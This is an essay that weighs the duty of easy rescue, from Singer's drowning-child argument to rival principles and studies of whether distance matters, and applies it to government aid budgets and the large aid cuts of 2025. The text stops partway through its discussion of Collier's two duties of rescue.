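# The duty to prevent large harms at small cost, and what it asks of government aid budgets

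## The drowning child and government aid

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to prevent severe harm to someone when you can do so at small cost to yourself. People who think that only results matter accept it, and so do most people who don't, because letting a stranger die to avoid a trivial loss seems wrong even without a moral theory. Philosophers disagree about how far the duty reaches, and in particular whether it extends to people in distant countries and whether it binds a government that spends its taxpayers' money. The last question matters in practice because the governments of the main donor countries spent 174.3 billion dollars on aid to poorer countries in 2025, almost a quarter less in real terms than the year before, and part of the money they withdrew had paid for food and medicine.

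### The pond

The modern discussion starts from "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971 and published in 1972. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant beside the death of a child.

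Singer's original essay describes the case in two sentences, and the rescuer only gets muddy clothes. Later versions raise the cost. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a web page from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge a tenth of their income, the rescuer ruins a pair of expensive shoes. This makes the rescue easier to compare with a donation, since both now cost money, but the rescuer also gives up a little more than in Singer's version.

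His argument around the pond runs as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, housing or medical treatment.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
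4. So people in rich countries ought to give the money, and they act wrongly if they do not.

Singer does not defend premise 1; he tells readers who reject it to read no further. His argument depends mostly on premise 2, and he also offers a weaker form of it, which he thinks would still change our way of life. Premise 3 is an empirical claim. He treats it as close to obvious because relief organisations with observers on the spot can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could help someone on his own block. Much of the later debate over aid is about premise 3.

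Singer presents the pond case as an application of premise 2. A reader can agree that he must save the child but doubt the general principle, because narrower principles also explain that duty. The case can serve separately as an analogy. If walking past the child is wrong, anyone who thinks it permissible to ignore a famine must explain how the two cases differ.

Singer rejects two proposed moral differences between saving the drowning child and helping distant refugees. The first is distance. He grants that we may know better how to help a neighbour, but holds that nearness itself has no moral importance. The second is the presence of other people who could help, which he thinks no more excuses him from giving than idle bystanders around the pond would excuse him from saving the child. He considers the argument that if five pounds from everyone in his position would feed all the refugees,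 he need give only five pounds. He replies that this would follow only if everyone else really gave. They will not, so a larger gift from him will prevent more suffering.

If Singer's argument works, some of what we call charity is a duty. People praise a donor for generosity but do not blame someone who buys new clothes instead. Singer thinks they should blame that person. Giving up the clothes to prevent a death would be as much a duty as wading into the pond to save the child.

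### Britain, Australia and the refugees

Singer criticizes governments in his first paragraph, though readers usually remember the essay as a challenge to private donors. When he wrote, Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million, more than most countries, as he acknowledged. Its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million and was expected to reach £440 million. Australia, also a relatively generous donor per head, had given less than one-twelfth of the cost of the new Sydney Opera House.

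Singer inferred that the British government valued Concorde more than thirty times as highly as the lives of nine million refugees. The ratio is slightly lower, since the £440 million Britain expected to spend on Concorde was 29.8 times its £14.75 million in aid, and the money already spent was about 19 times the aid. The inference is also loose, because a government's spending on two things is a poor guide to how it values them. It may, for instance, expect other donors to pay. But the figures do show that Britain could afford more. Singer put the cost of keeping all the refugees alive for a year at £464 million (roughly £52 each), which is close to Britain's expected bill for Concorde. All donors together had given about £65 million, enough for about seven weeks.

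Singer doubted that private gifts let governments escape their responsibility for overseas aid, as some people who saw aid as the state's job claimed. He thought a government was more likely to conclude from a lack of private gifts that the public was not interested in aid. But he agreed that rich governments should give many times what they were giving, and that citizens should campaign for it.

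Singer does not say why a principle about what *we* ought to do should bind a state. The rescuer in his example muddies his own clothes, whereas an official who votes for aid spends money that belongs, or belonged, to taxpayers, and holds an office whose main purpose is to serve them. Whether these facts weaken the duty depends partly on one's general view of morality.

### Where the two moral views part

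Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and in its usual form it counts everyone's interests equally. Common-sense morality, the everyday view, considers results but also special ties, rights, promises, limits on sacrifice and the difference between harming and not helping. Singer leans towards consequentialism, but he wrote premise 2 so that others could accept it. It requires us to prevent what is bad but not to promote what is good, and he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can excuse us from helping.

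Both views require the rescue at the pond. Over aid they divide on five points:

- A consequentialist wants a rich country to keep giving until the next pound would do as much good at home as abroad, while common-sense morality allows people to stop well short of that.
- Consequentialists give a foreigner's life the same weight as a citizen's, whereas most people think that a government has special obligations to its own citizens.
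- Common-sense morality treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, a distinction to which consequentialists attach no importance in itself and which becomes awkward when a government stops a treatment that it has been supplying.
- A broken pledge of aid matters to a consequentialist only through its effects, but on the everyday view it can also wrong the people to whom the government made it.
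- Taxing people to fund aid is justified for a consequentialist whenever the money does more good that way, while common-sense morality gives earners a claim to their income that a good cause does not automatically defeat.

In this list, neither common-sense morality nor consequentialism is always the stricter view. Common-sense morality requires less of a government that has never given much, but it may be harsher on one that abandons patients who were relying on its word. A consequentialist who became convinced that some kind of aid did more harm than good would have to oppose it.

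### What governments count as aid

The usual measure of government aid is official development assistance (ODA). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, compiles it through a committee of 34 donors. According to OECD's *Official development assistance*, ODA must come from an official agency, aim mainly at the economic development and welfare of developing countries, and be a grant or a loan on soft terms. For loans to the governments of the poorest countries, the portion that the soft terms make a gift must be at least 45 percent of the loan. Starting with the 2018 figures, the headline total has counted only the gift portion of loans.

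Military equipment and anti-terrorism work do not count as official development assistance (ODA). Some support for refugees does, including the cost of looking after them inside the donor country, according to OECD's *ODA* (2024). OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts these in-country costs at 23.0 billion dollars, or 13.2 percent of all ODA, compared with the 15.5 billion dollars that the same donors gave directly in humanitarian assistance. Housing a refugee can also be a rescue, but the ODA total measures how much effort donors make, not how much they spend on saving lives abroad.

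Three kinds of aid matter for the argument. Emergency relief brings food, shelter and medical care to people in a war, famine or flood, and it most resembles the pond case because the danger is immediate. Health programmes pay for work such as malaria control and HIV treatment, often for many years. The best known is PEPFAR, which the United States began in 2003 to treat and prevent HIV abroad. The country has since spent more than 120 billion dollars on it. One missed payment may not kill anyone that day, but HIV patients need their drugs indefinitely. Long-term development aid funds schools, farming, water systems, roads and public administration. Its benefits come slowly and are hard to trace to any one person's survival.

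Different kinds of aid compete for money. In 1971, Singer warned that India might have to feed refugees from East Bengal out of its development budget, and so leave more of its own people to starve later.

Donors also have a target for total aid. Singer mentions that Western societies regarded 1 percent of national product as an acceptable level. The OECD traces that figure to a 1958 proposal by the World Council of Churches, which covered private flows of money as well as government aid. Since no government can control private capital, reformers wanted a separate target for official money. The economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much outside capital developing economies needed to grow at a desirable rate, and his work led to a proposed target of 0.75 percent. In 1969 an international commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, recommended 0.7 percent, and the United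 Nations General Assembly adopted that figure in October 1970. The target therefore came from an estimate of what growth required, not from the cost of preventing deaths or from what donors could spare without real sacrifice. A country could meet it and still fail in a duty of rescue, or miss it and fulfil that duty.

It is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest that a country breaks a promise by missing the target. The official notes to Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* say the 1970 resolution "committed" all economically advanced countries to 0.7 percent by 1975. But Development Initiatives quotes softer wording from the resolution, that each country "will exert its best efforts" to get there. The United States said at the time that it did not subscribe to specific targets. The charge of promise-breaking is therefore stronger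 against Britain, which legislated on the target, than against the United States.

### The freeze and the cuts

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American foreign development aid while officials reviewed it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14169* (2025) justified the pause on the ground that the aid "industry and bureaucracy" did not serve American interests and in many cases opposed American values. Four days later, the State Department told existing projects to stop work. According to Roots of Development's *USAID Freeze Timeline*, there were a few exceptions, including emergency food as well as military finance for Israel and Egypt, and a waiver for life-saving humanitarian assistance followed on 28 January.

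The waiver did not restore normal service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025) describes invoices paid late despite court orders and cites reports that officials froze, relaunched, terminated and then revived some projects.

Most of the damage was to the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of the country's aid since 1961 and worked in about 130 countries in 2024. On 10 March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that 83 percent of its programmes had been cut. ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete* noted that his department had given a figure above 90 percent in a court case earlier that month. USAID stopped running aid on 1 July, and the State Department took over what was left. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency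 for International Development* (2025), Congress then cancelled 7.9 billion dollars it had already approved for diplomacy and aid, most of it for USAID's programmes.

The later count is nearer to the figure given in court. *Foreign Assistance* (2026), by auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that USAID terminated about 6,780 of 7,510 awards, or nine in ten, between January 2025 and March 2026. The terminated awards made up about three-fifths of the money committed to all 7,510 since 2015, because the surviving awards were larger on average. USAID's staff fell from about 13,600 to 241.

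American aid continued, but the size of its fall depends on the measure used. *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that federal agencies paid out $47.3 billion in aid, as the American government defines it, in the fiscal year to September 2025. That was the lowest amount since 2004, adjusted for inflation, even though the fiscal year began more than three months before the freeze. By the OECD's measure, the United States gave $29.0 billion in calendar year 2025.

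New U.S. aid commitments fell faster than payments between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, found that development and humanitarian payments dropped from 41.4 to 33.3 billion dollars, while commitments to future spending dropped from 48.8 to 26.5 billion. In the two main humanitarian accounts, commitments fell from 13.5 to 5.4 billion. By the end of March 2026, payments were still at 72 percent of their level two years earlier.

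Congress and the president have since disagreed over how much to cut. For fiscal 2026 Congress approved about 50 billion dollars for diplomacy and foreign assistance together, 16 percent less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* reports that the administration has requested 37.79 billion for 2027.

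Other large donors cut as well, and 2025 was the first year in which the five biggest all reduced their aid together.

| Donor | ODA in 2025, billion dollars | Real change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29.1 | −17.4% |
| United States | 29.0 | −56.9% |
| United Kingdom | 17.2 | −10.8% |
| Japan | 16.2 | −5.6% |
| France | 14.5 | −10.9% |
| All 34 donors | 174.3 | −23.1% |

The total equals 0.26 percent of the donors' combined national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024, and the OECD calls the fall the largest in the history of ODA. Aid fell 23.1 percent after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, or 19 percent from $215.1 billion without those adjustments. The United States accounts for three-quarters of the drop. Meeting the 0.7 percent target would have taken about $470 billion. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target. A few donors, including Spain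 and Sweden, raised their aid by around a tenth.

The poorest places lost more than the average. Direct aid from these governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent, and humanitarian assistance fell by 35.8 percent. Ukraine received more than all the countries of sub-Saharan Africa together, 44.9 billion dollars including money from European Union institutions, though a large part of Ukraine's aid was loans.

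The OECD lowered its April forecast in June 2026. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026, to 152 billion dollars or 0.23 percent of national income, and will reach 0.21 percent by 2028. These figures count loans by cash flow, so they are slightly lower than the headline series. The report lists strained public finances and pressure to spend more on defence among the causes. Donors are choosing to cut aid, since the total would have grown by 1.4 percent in 2026 if they had held it at its 2025 share of income.

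The forecast for health is the most alarming part and also the least certain. The OECD projects that health aid will fall by 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, with malaria control losing up to 59.6 percent and tuberculosis control up to 57.2 percent. These sector cuts are estimated, not observed. The OECD applied each donor's 2024 spending pattern to its smaller total, so its harsher scenario assumes that the United States cut every sector alike. But Kenny and Collinson report that tuberculosis and malaria were the only sectors in which USAID's commitments rose in fiscal 2025. That makes the worst malaria and tuberculosis figures doubtful, though commitments do not guarantee that drugs arrived. The OECD's final data for 2025, with the breakdown by sector, are due in December 2026 and had not appeared in the first days of the month. On 26 November, *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and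 De Fraia 2026) still cited the preliminary fall of 23 percent.

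## Which version of the duty to apply

Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must save the child, but philosophers' versions of the duty behind that judgment differ on how bad the harm must be and how much the rescuer must give up to prevent it. These differences hardly matter at the pond, where a child's life is at stake and the rescuer only gets muddy clothes. For a government, the choice of version can determine whether it owes a little aid or most of what it could spare.

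Four versions cover most of the debate: Singer's strong principle, his moderate principle, T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, and Richard Miller's pair of principles, which treat rescue and general charity as separate duties.

### Singer's two principles

Premise 2 of Singer's argument is the strong principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In Singer's 1972 version the harm had only to be bad, but *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness* (Cullity 1994) notes that Singer later wrote "very bad". The principle weighs the rescuer's sacrifice against the victim's loss, so the worse the harm, the more the rescuer must be ready to give up. If a life is at stake, losing most of his savings might not excuse him from helping.

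Under the moderate principle, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Such a sacrifice excuses the rescuer even if the victim stands to lose far more. Taken literally, the principle would require almost nothing, since any pleasure has some moral weight. The *Study Guide* to Singer's essay, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, therefore takes "significant" to mean weighty. It counts a good life for one's own child as significant, but not designer clothes. The guide concedes that many interests fall in between, and it suggests the pond as a test. Someone who thinks of expensive clothes as part of her identity may change her mind if she asks whether she would let a child drown to keep them.

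The two principles have different implications when a rescue is dangerous. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, quotes a case by Jonathan Quong in which a man can save the drowning child only by becoming paraplegic. Most people think he may refuse. The moderate principle allows him to, because the use of one's legs is plainly significant, but the strong principle requires him to save the child unless paralysis is comparable to death.

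The strong principle requires almost as much of a donor as consequentialism does. If giving breaks no promise and violates no right, he must continue until the next gift would mean sacrificing something comparable to what it prevents, which is about where a consequentialist would stop. Another of Bauhn's cases shows that the two views still differ. You are hurrying to post money that will save ten people from starvation, but only if you post it today, and on the way you see a child drowning. Saving her would make you miss the post. A consequentialist has to let her drown, since ten deaths are worse than one. The strong principle excuses you for letting her drown, but it is less clear that it obliges you to, because the death of a child is arguably comparable to the deaths of ten strangers.

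Most people would save the child in the pond rather than feed the ten. Bauhn defends this choice because somebody else might still feed the ten, whereas nobody else can reach the pond. If you alone could save either, he would choose the ten. The British philosopher David Miller goes further in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He thinks we must save the person in front of us even when we know that walking on would save more lives. Consequentialists can answer that helping whoever is in front of us is usually the best rule, because an immediate rescue is more certain to work, or that the belief that we must do so is a quirk of psychology. The disagreement is deep, but it matters little for easy rescues in ordinary cases, where nobody else will die if the rescuer stops to help.

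Cullity doubts that Singer's argument is as neutral between moral theories as Singer intended, because some non-consequentialists deny that an act's rightness ever depends on how good or bad its results are from an impersonal standpoint. They would save the child without accepting the strong principle. Cullity still believes that a different argument, which assumes no moral theory, supports Singer's first conclusion, that affluent people who give nothing to aid agencies act wrongly.

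The moderate principle faces less resistance because it never requires a person to give up anything she counts as morally significant, which can include rights, promises and family ties. The *Study Guide* can therefore argue for donating from premises that non-consequentialists could accept.

### Scanlon's Rescue Principle

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Under one of these rules, the Rescue Principle, it is wrong for someone not to help if they can prevent something very bad, or relieve another person's "dire plight", by "making only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". A moderate sacrifice can be significant, so Scanlon's principle may require a rescue that Singer's moderate principle would not.

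On this view, we justify the duty by comparing individuals' objections one at a time. Someone in mortal danger has a far stronger objection to a rule that lets others ignore him than a rescuer has to a rule that requires a small sacrifice from her. This comparison doesn't involve adding up welfare across a population, so the principle needs no consequentialist premise.

A duty of rescue can also rest on rights. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth imagined Carr, an excellent swimmer, lying on a deserted beach beside a motorboat and a long rope while Davis drowns a few yards away. Carr can't be bothered to help. Gewirth thinks Carr violates a duty because he knows that Davis will suffer a basic harm unless he acts, and he could act without a comparable loss to himself. Bauhn, who develops this version, excuses a rescuer only if helping would mean totally and permanently losing some ability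 that a person needs in order to act at all, so an opera singer who would only catch a cold must still help.

Scanlon and Gewirth both give a government that rejects consequentialism reason to take the duty to rescue seriously, if that duty binds governments at all. But David Miller objects that Scanlon's rule, like Singer's, is about preventing harm in general and does not explain what is special about encountering a person in danger. If he is right, Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond supports aid spending less strongly than it supports saving the child. Richard Miller's principles distinguish between encountering someone in danger and preventing harm in general.

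### Richard Miller's pair

Richard Miller thinks Singer's conclusion that we must give up occasional luxuries misreads ordinary morality. In *Beneficence, duty and distance* (2004), he proposes two principles instead. Nearby Rescue is a duty to save people in imminent peril whom we encounter nearby. In his view, it comes from a special responsiveness to urgent danger nearby rather than from a broader duty to do good. The Principle of Sympathy covers everyone else in need.

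*Miller's Tale* (Slater 2021) sets out and criticizes Miller's principle of sympathy, which applies to a person's standing attitude rather than to single acts. Under this principle, our basic concern for people in need should be strong enough that giving in line with any greater concern would carry a significant risk of making our own lives worse, assuming we meet our other responsibilities. It need not be stronger. Slightly worse clothes or meals do not count as a worse life, but giving up a worthwhile goal we identify with does, even a refined one such as a trained taste in music. Miller thinks most people who are not poor would still have to give much more than they do.

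Slater has three objections to the principle. It is too easy on some rich people, since someone whose life revolves around visiting every capital city may spend tens of thousands of dollars on it while people with cheaper interests have to give. It is too harsh on some people who start poor and unexpectedly do well. It also does not specify the baseline from which to measure a worse life. Slater imagines Noah, who loves whisky and gives away a tenth of his modest income. If the baseline is his life without donating, giving deprives him of a good bottle every month, and he seems entitled to stop. If the baseline is his current life, continuing to give makes it no worse.

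The missing baseline makes Sympathy very hard to apply to an aid budget. A finance minister who proposes a cut will compare taxpayers' lives with and without the existing aid, while an opponent will say that taxpayers have lived with the aid for years without noticing. Sympathy is also written for individuals, and since a state has no life of its own to worsen, a government has to read the principle as a limit on what aid may cost citizens. Miller argues that Sympathy does not cover everything rich countries owe, because relations between people in rich and poor countries may create further obligations.

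### One choice under each principle

The principles give different answers when a government has to give something up. Suppose it can keep a life-saving health programme running abroad only by cancelling a new aircraft for its ministers, its public libraries, or a cancer service at home that saves slightly fewer lives. Suppose too that it owes its own citizens no more than it owes foreigners, which most people would dispute.

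| Principle | Ministers' aircraft | Public libraries | Cancer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Cancel | Cancel, if the lives saved outweigh the loss | Cancel |
| Strong principle | Cancel | Cancel | May keep |
| Moderate principle | Cancel | May keep | May keep |
| Rescue Principle | Cancel | Depends on whether the loss to each citizen is at most moderate | May keep |
| Sympathy | Cancel | May keep, if people's lives would be worse without them | May keep |
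| Nearby Rescue | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Every principle that covers distant people implies that keeping the aircraft is wrong. The strong principle and the weaker ones have different implications for the libraries, which are the more typical case because most of what governments buy is valuable but less important than a life. The strong principle could require governments to give up a large share of such spending before reaching its limit.

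### How much cost, and how many rescues

Even the mildest wording of the duty is hard to apply. Bioethicists often cite the duty of easy rescue in debates about drug trials and organ donation. Rulli and Millum (2014) argue in *Rescuing the duty to rescue* that the standard statement of this duty, which covers rescues at "minimal cost", leaves two large questions open.

One difference between versions is the duty's force, or how large a cost must be to override it. In an influential textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress excuse people from rescues that carry very significant risks, costs or burdens. Rulli and Millum doubt that the limit is so low. Suppose a man can save a child trapped on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must do it, though nobody would call the cost minimal. Rulli and Millum also describe malaria researchers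 in Mali who discover that a woman in their study has a heart defect that doctors there cannot treat. Flying her abroad for surgery would probably save her life, but it would be very expensive. If the sports car case is a fair guide, the researchers or their sponsors may have to pay for the surgery, though a strict duty of *easy* rescue would not require them to.

The other question is scope, meaning how many people the duty covers. Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who are studying some other disease can cheaply treat a participant with cerebral malaria. They could equally treat her neighbours, and a doctor who never leaves home could send the same money. Each rescue is easy, yet the series has no obvious end. (How to count the cost of repeated rescues is a large problem in itself.)

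Rulli and Millum think that institutions are better placed than individuals to answer both questions. A government can spread the cost across its taxpayers, and its reason for setting a limit is fairness to others with claims on the same money, not self-interest. But they give no figure for the limit, and they assign institutions primary responsibility for their own constituents, which is a problem for overseas aid. David Miller doesn't try to fix the limit either, and says only that the cost must be significantly less than the harm.

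### From the pond to another country

Limiting the duty to people nearby would make its scope easy to settle. It would cover emergency care for a traveller who collapses at an airport but not famine relief abroad. Singer simply denied that distance matters. Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, tried to prove that it doesn't by comparing cases.

In his Vintage Sedan case, you come across a man by a country road who has cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away. His blood would ruin your leather seats, which would cost more than 5,000 dollars to restore, so you drive off without him. In his Envelope case, UNICEF writes to ask you for 100 dollars. You throw the letter away, and more than thirty children die whom the money would have saved.

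People condemn the driver and excuse the person who ignored the letter. Unger finds this puzzling, because the obvious differences give more reason to help the children. Helping them costs a fiftieth as much and prevents deaths instead of the loss of a limb, and unlike the trespasser, they did nothing to cause their trouble. He then considers other differences, including physical distance, the number of people who could help and whether the problem is an emergency or chronic. He argues that none of them, alone or in combination, justifies the harsher verdict on the driver. He attributes the verdicts largely to how conspicuous the need is, since we see the bleeding man but not the children.

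Unger assumed that about three dollars would save a child's life, though he warned that the true figure might be higher. The *Study Guide* puts it at a few thousand dollars, even through the best charities. The fair comparison is now between spending 5,000 dollars to save a stranger's leg and spending the same amount to save perhaps one or two children's lives, so the puzzle remains but is less dramatic.

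Conspicuousness affects public spending. Rulli and Millum recall Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Oregon's public health insurance refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Television coverage of his case caused outrage and helped start a reform of the state's health plan. Patients who would have lost out if the money had gone to transplants got no such coverage. Rulli and Millum think that the urge to save people we can identify is a fact of psychology and gives no moral reason to prefer them.

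Cullity describes a good objection to Unger's kind of argument, one that others had already made. Most people find the moral difference between a child drowning in front of them and a child starving abroad about as obvious as the duty to save the drowning child, so it is arbitrary to trust one intuition and discard the other. Examining the features of an emergency one by one and finding none that matters on its own also proves little, because the same method could "show" that torture is acceptable. The objection shifts attention to whether anyone can give a reason why distance would matter, though it does not establish that it does.

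Frances Kamm has tried hardest to show that distance matters morally. Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, describes the usual question as whether we owe more to a stranger just because he is physically near, with everything else equal. Her positive case, as the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* summarizes it, is that what is close looms larger to a human being than what is far away, that morality permits us to act from that perspective, and that if we do, we acquire strong duties to those near us. Kamm thinks we have greater responsibility for the area around us, including both victims in it and threats in it that will harm people elsewhere.

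Kamm also argues that a person can be close to a victim through something the person controls. She imagines people with arms long enough to stretch across India. David Miller thinks such fantasies are an unreliable guide to our actual duties, but governments are in nearly the same position as the people Kamm imagines. A donor government with staff and medicine in a patient's town is close to the patient in Kamm's extended sense, even if its capital is an ocean away.

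David Miller thinks that distance has no moral importance in itself and that nearness matters because of what usually comes with it. The person nearby is often the only one who can help, so the victim is uniquely vulnerable to his choice. The two also meet face to face. And just as we claim control over the space around our bodies, we should accept some responsibility for what happens in it. Each ground has exceptions. A drone operator might be the only person able to save someone she sees through a remote camera, an unconscious victim can't meet the rescuer face to face, and we may have a duty to save a swimmer a hundred yards out, well beyond our personal space. Miller therefore allows that the duty might occasionally hold at a distance. He adds a practical argument that limiting it to people nearby keeps it from severely restricting the rescuer's freedom.

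Unique vulnerability is the most persuasive of these grounds, and it has little to do with distance. Miller does say closeness is a good sign of it, "at least for individual agents". If a government is the only supplier of a patient's HIV drugs, she depends on it much as the child depends on the passer-by. The comparison is weaker when many donors could pay for the same food or school.

The *Study Guide* replies to appeals to distance with a variation on the pond. If you could save a child drowning in another country by paying some money and pressing a button, surely you would have to press it. Anyone who agrees has to explain what difference distance still makes. Anna Hartford, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, points out that if nearness strengthens the duty, the countries with the greatest obligation to refugees are those next to a war, which are not necessarily the best able to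 help. Refugees would also have a reason to make dangerous journeys to get close enough to have a stronger claim.

### What experiments show about distance

The intuition behind Nearby Rescue loses some of its authority if ordinary people give distance no weight once they set aside the factors that usually accompany it. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann note that we usually learn about a nearby victim more directly, are more likely to belong to the same group and can help more effectively. Any of these could make people feel more obliged, and earlier comparisons had not separated them from distance. Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that did, and found that distance by itself did not affect people's judgments of how strongly they ought to help.

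In a companion study, *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) varied how close the helper's means were to the victim. Some participants judged cases separately and others compared them. Under some conditions, people felt a stronger obligation to help when the means were close to the victim, which fits Kamm's thought about long arms.

Later evidence points partly the other way. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter*, studied 406 children and adults in the United States. In their first experiment, 108 children aged five to nine and 96 adults heard about pairs of strangers who lived within walking distance or a plane journey apart, and whose food, music and games were similar or different. After the experimenter explained that one can help distant people by giving money, participants said whether one stranger would "have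 to" help the other. Older children and adults took physical distance into account more than younger children did. Only the adults thought people had a greater duty to help those similar to themselves. When a second experiment used explicit group membership instead of similarity, participants of all ages generally thought people owed more to members of their own group.

This study is not a strict replication, and it does not overturn the 2013 result. Marshall and Wilks acknowledge that participants may still have thought it easier to help someone close by, one of the factors Nagel and Waldmann tried to remove. Each participant also judged near and far pairs in turn, which may have suggested that distance ought to matter. Marshall and Wilks also describe an older survey by Baron and Miller in which American and Indian students felt less responsible for donating bone marrow to a stranger across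 the world than to one in their own town. The Indian students felt more responsible in every condition, so culture also affects these judgments.

*Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer 2025) reports a German study in which two master's students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel, asked 630 people online whether they would help a child who needed a kidney, either by donating one or by giving a third of their income for two years. The study found no detectable difference in willingness to help between a child in the neighbourhood and one elsewhere in the same federal state, but people were less willing to help a child in a distant country of the Global South. That drop may reflect the child being in a foreign country more than the distance. The students also asked what people would do, not what they owed.

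Together, the studies give little support to the idea that distance matters in itself. They fit better with the view that people care about whether the recipients belong to their group and whether help will work. Effectiveness clearly matters morally. Whether shared nationality does is a separate question from whether distance does. Surveys can show what people believe about their duties, but not whether those beliefs are right.

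### The version most parties accept

Despite these disagreements, the common minimum is that anyone who can prevent a death or similarly severe harm, at small cost and without wronging anybody else, ought to do so. Supporters of Singer's strong principle accept this and think we ought to do more. It also fits his moderate principle, Scanlon's rule and Gewirth's account of rights. Richard Miller accepts it for nearby emergencies, and for distant people he requires a general readiness to give, which has similar results when the cost is low. David Miller accepts it less readily, because he thinks a distant person's need usually gives us a reason to help but not a duty.

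A few people reject even this minimum because they believe morality forbids only harming others, which implies that the passer-by may let the child drown. Others hold that doing so would be disgraceful but would not violate the child's rights.

The minimum duty covers only part of an aid budget. It covers emergency food and HIV drugs if they work and cost the donor little. It usually does not cover roads or universities, although both count as official development assistance. A government that wants to defend funding them needs a different argument.

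## Whether a government can owe the duty and tax people to meet it

Singer's rescuer bears the cost himself, but a government passes it on to taxpayers, some of whom would rather keep their money. Even if every citizen has a duty of easy rescue, we need a further argument to show that a government has one too, and another to show that it may make unwilling citizens pay.

A state might owe foreigners help that needs no new tax, such as dropping a tariff on their crops. It might also be free, but not obliged, to spend taxes on aid, just as it may choose to build an opera house.

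### Pooling a duty that citizens already have

The simplest argument for extending the duty to governments starts from the duties of individuals. If each of a million people ought to give a little to save strangers, they can give separately or through a common fund, and the state is a common fund they already have. On this view, a tax for emergency aid only collects what people already owe.

Pooling also makes the duty more definite. Gilabert (2006), in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge*, calls a duty imperfect when nobody can say precisely when and how a particular person must fulfil it. For example, everyone has some reason to protect others from assault, but no particular neighbour has to guard a particular person. Institutions turn this vague duty into exact ones, including a police officer's duty to respond and a taxpayer's duty to fund the police.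 An aid budget can do the same for rescue abroad, where no particular Canadian owes food to a particular refugee until somebody decides who pays, how much, and who delivers it.

A tax also largely settles a disagreement about fairness. *Global Poverty*, an entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, describes Liam Murphy's complaint that under a principle like Singer's, conscientious people must do their own share and also the shares of everyone who shirks. Murphy would limit each person's burden to what it would be if everybody complied. Singer's answer, that the refugees still need the money, is hard to dismiss. But when payment is compulsory, nearly everybody complies, so Singer and Murphy have much less to disagree about.

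A state can also do things a private donor can't. A donor can pay for a year of HIV drugs, but she can't negotiate with a foreign health ministry, supply clinics across a whole country and commit to doing so for twenty years. Charities can do some of this, but private appeals were never likely to raise enough to keep all the refugees from East Bengal alive for a year.

Some writers add that people who benefit from a practice of rescue must help to maintain it. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of sailors, who are all safer because they rescue one another, so even a sailor who has never needed help must do his part. This argument works well for a lifeboat service or a local food bank but poorly for overseas aid, since few taxpayers in rich countries will ever depend on help from Chad.

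Pooling can transfer to the state only what citizens owe, and a family that cannot spare anything without a serious loss has no duty of easy rescue. The argument therefore supports funding aid with taxes that fall mainly on people who can afford them, not with a tax on bread, which poor families would also pay. Supporters of pooling also need a further argument that the state may enforce the duty of rescue, since it may not enforce every duty. I may have a duty to visit a sick friend, for example, but the police may not force me to go.

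### Collier's two duties of rescue

The British economist Paul Collier tries to fill the gap by asking what taxpayers believe. In *The Ethical Foundations of Aid*, Collier (2016) argues that tax-funded aid must meet obligations to foreigners that ordinary people widely recognise, because compelling people to pay for it would otherwise risk being "an abuse of collective power". He expects these obligations to fall far short of what people owe their fellow citizens, partly because citizens can expect to return one another's generosity. He thinks the obligations to foreigners consist of two duties of rescue.

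The first duty Collier describes is to rescue people from catastrophe, meaning avoidable death from hunger, disaster or disease. As evidence that people recognise this duty, he notes that half of American households gave money after the 2010 Haiti earthquake and millions of British households gave during the 1984 Ethiopian famine. He compares aid with defence. A society responds collectively when it is threatened, and in his view it may also do so when it is moved by other people's suffering.

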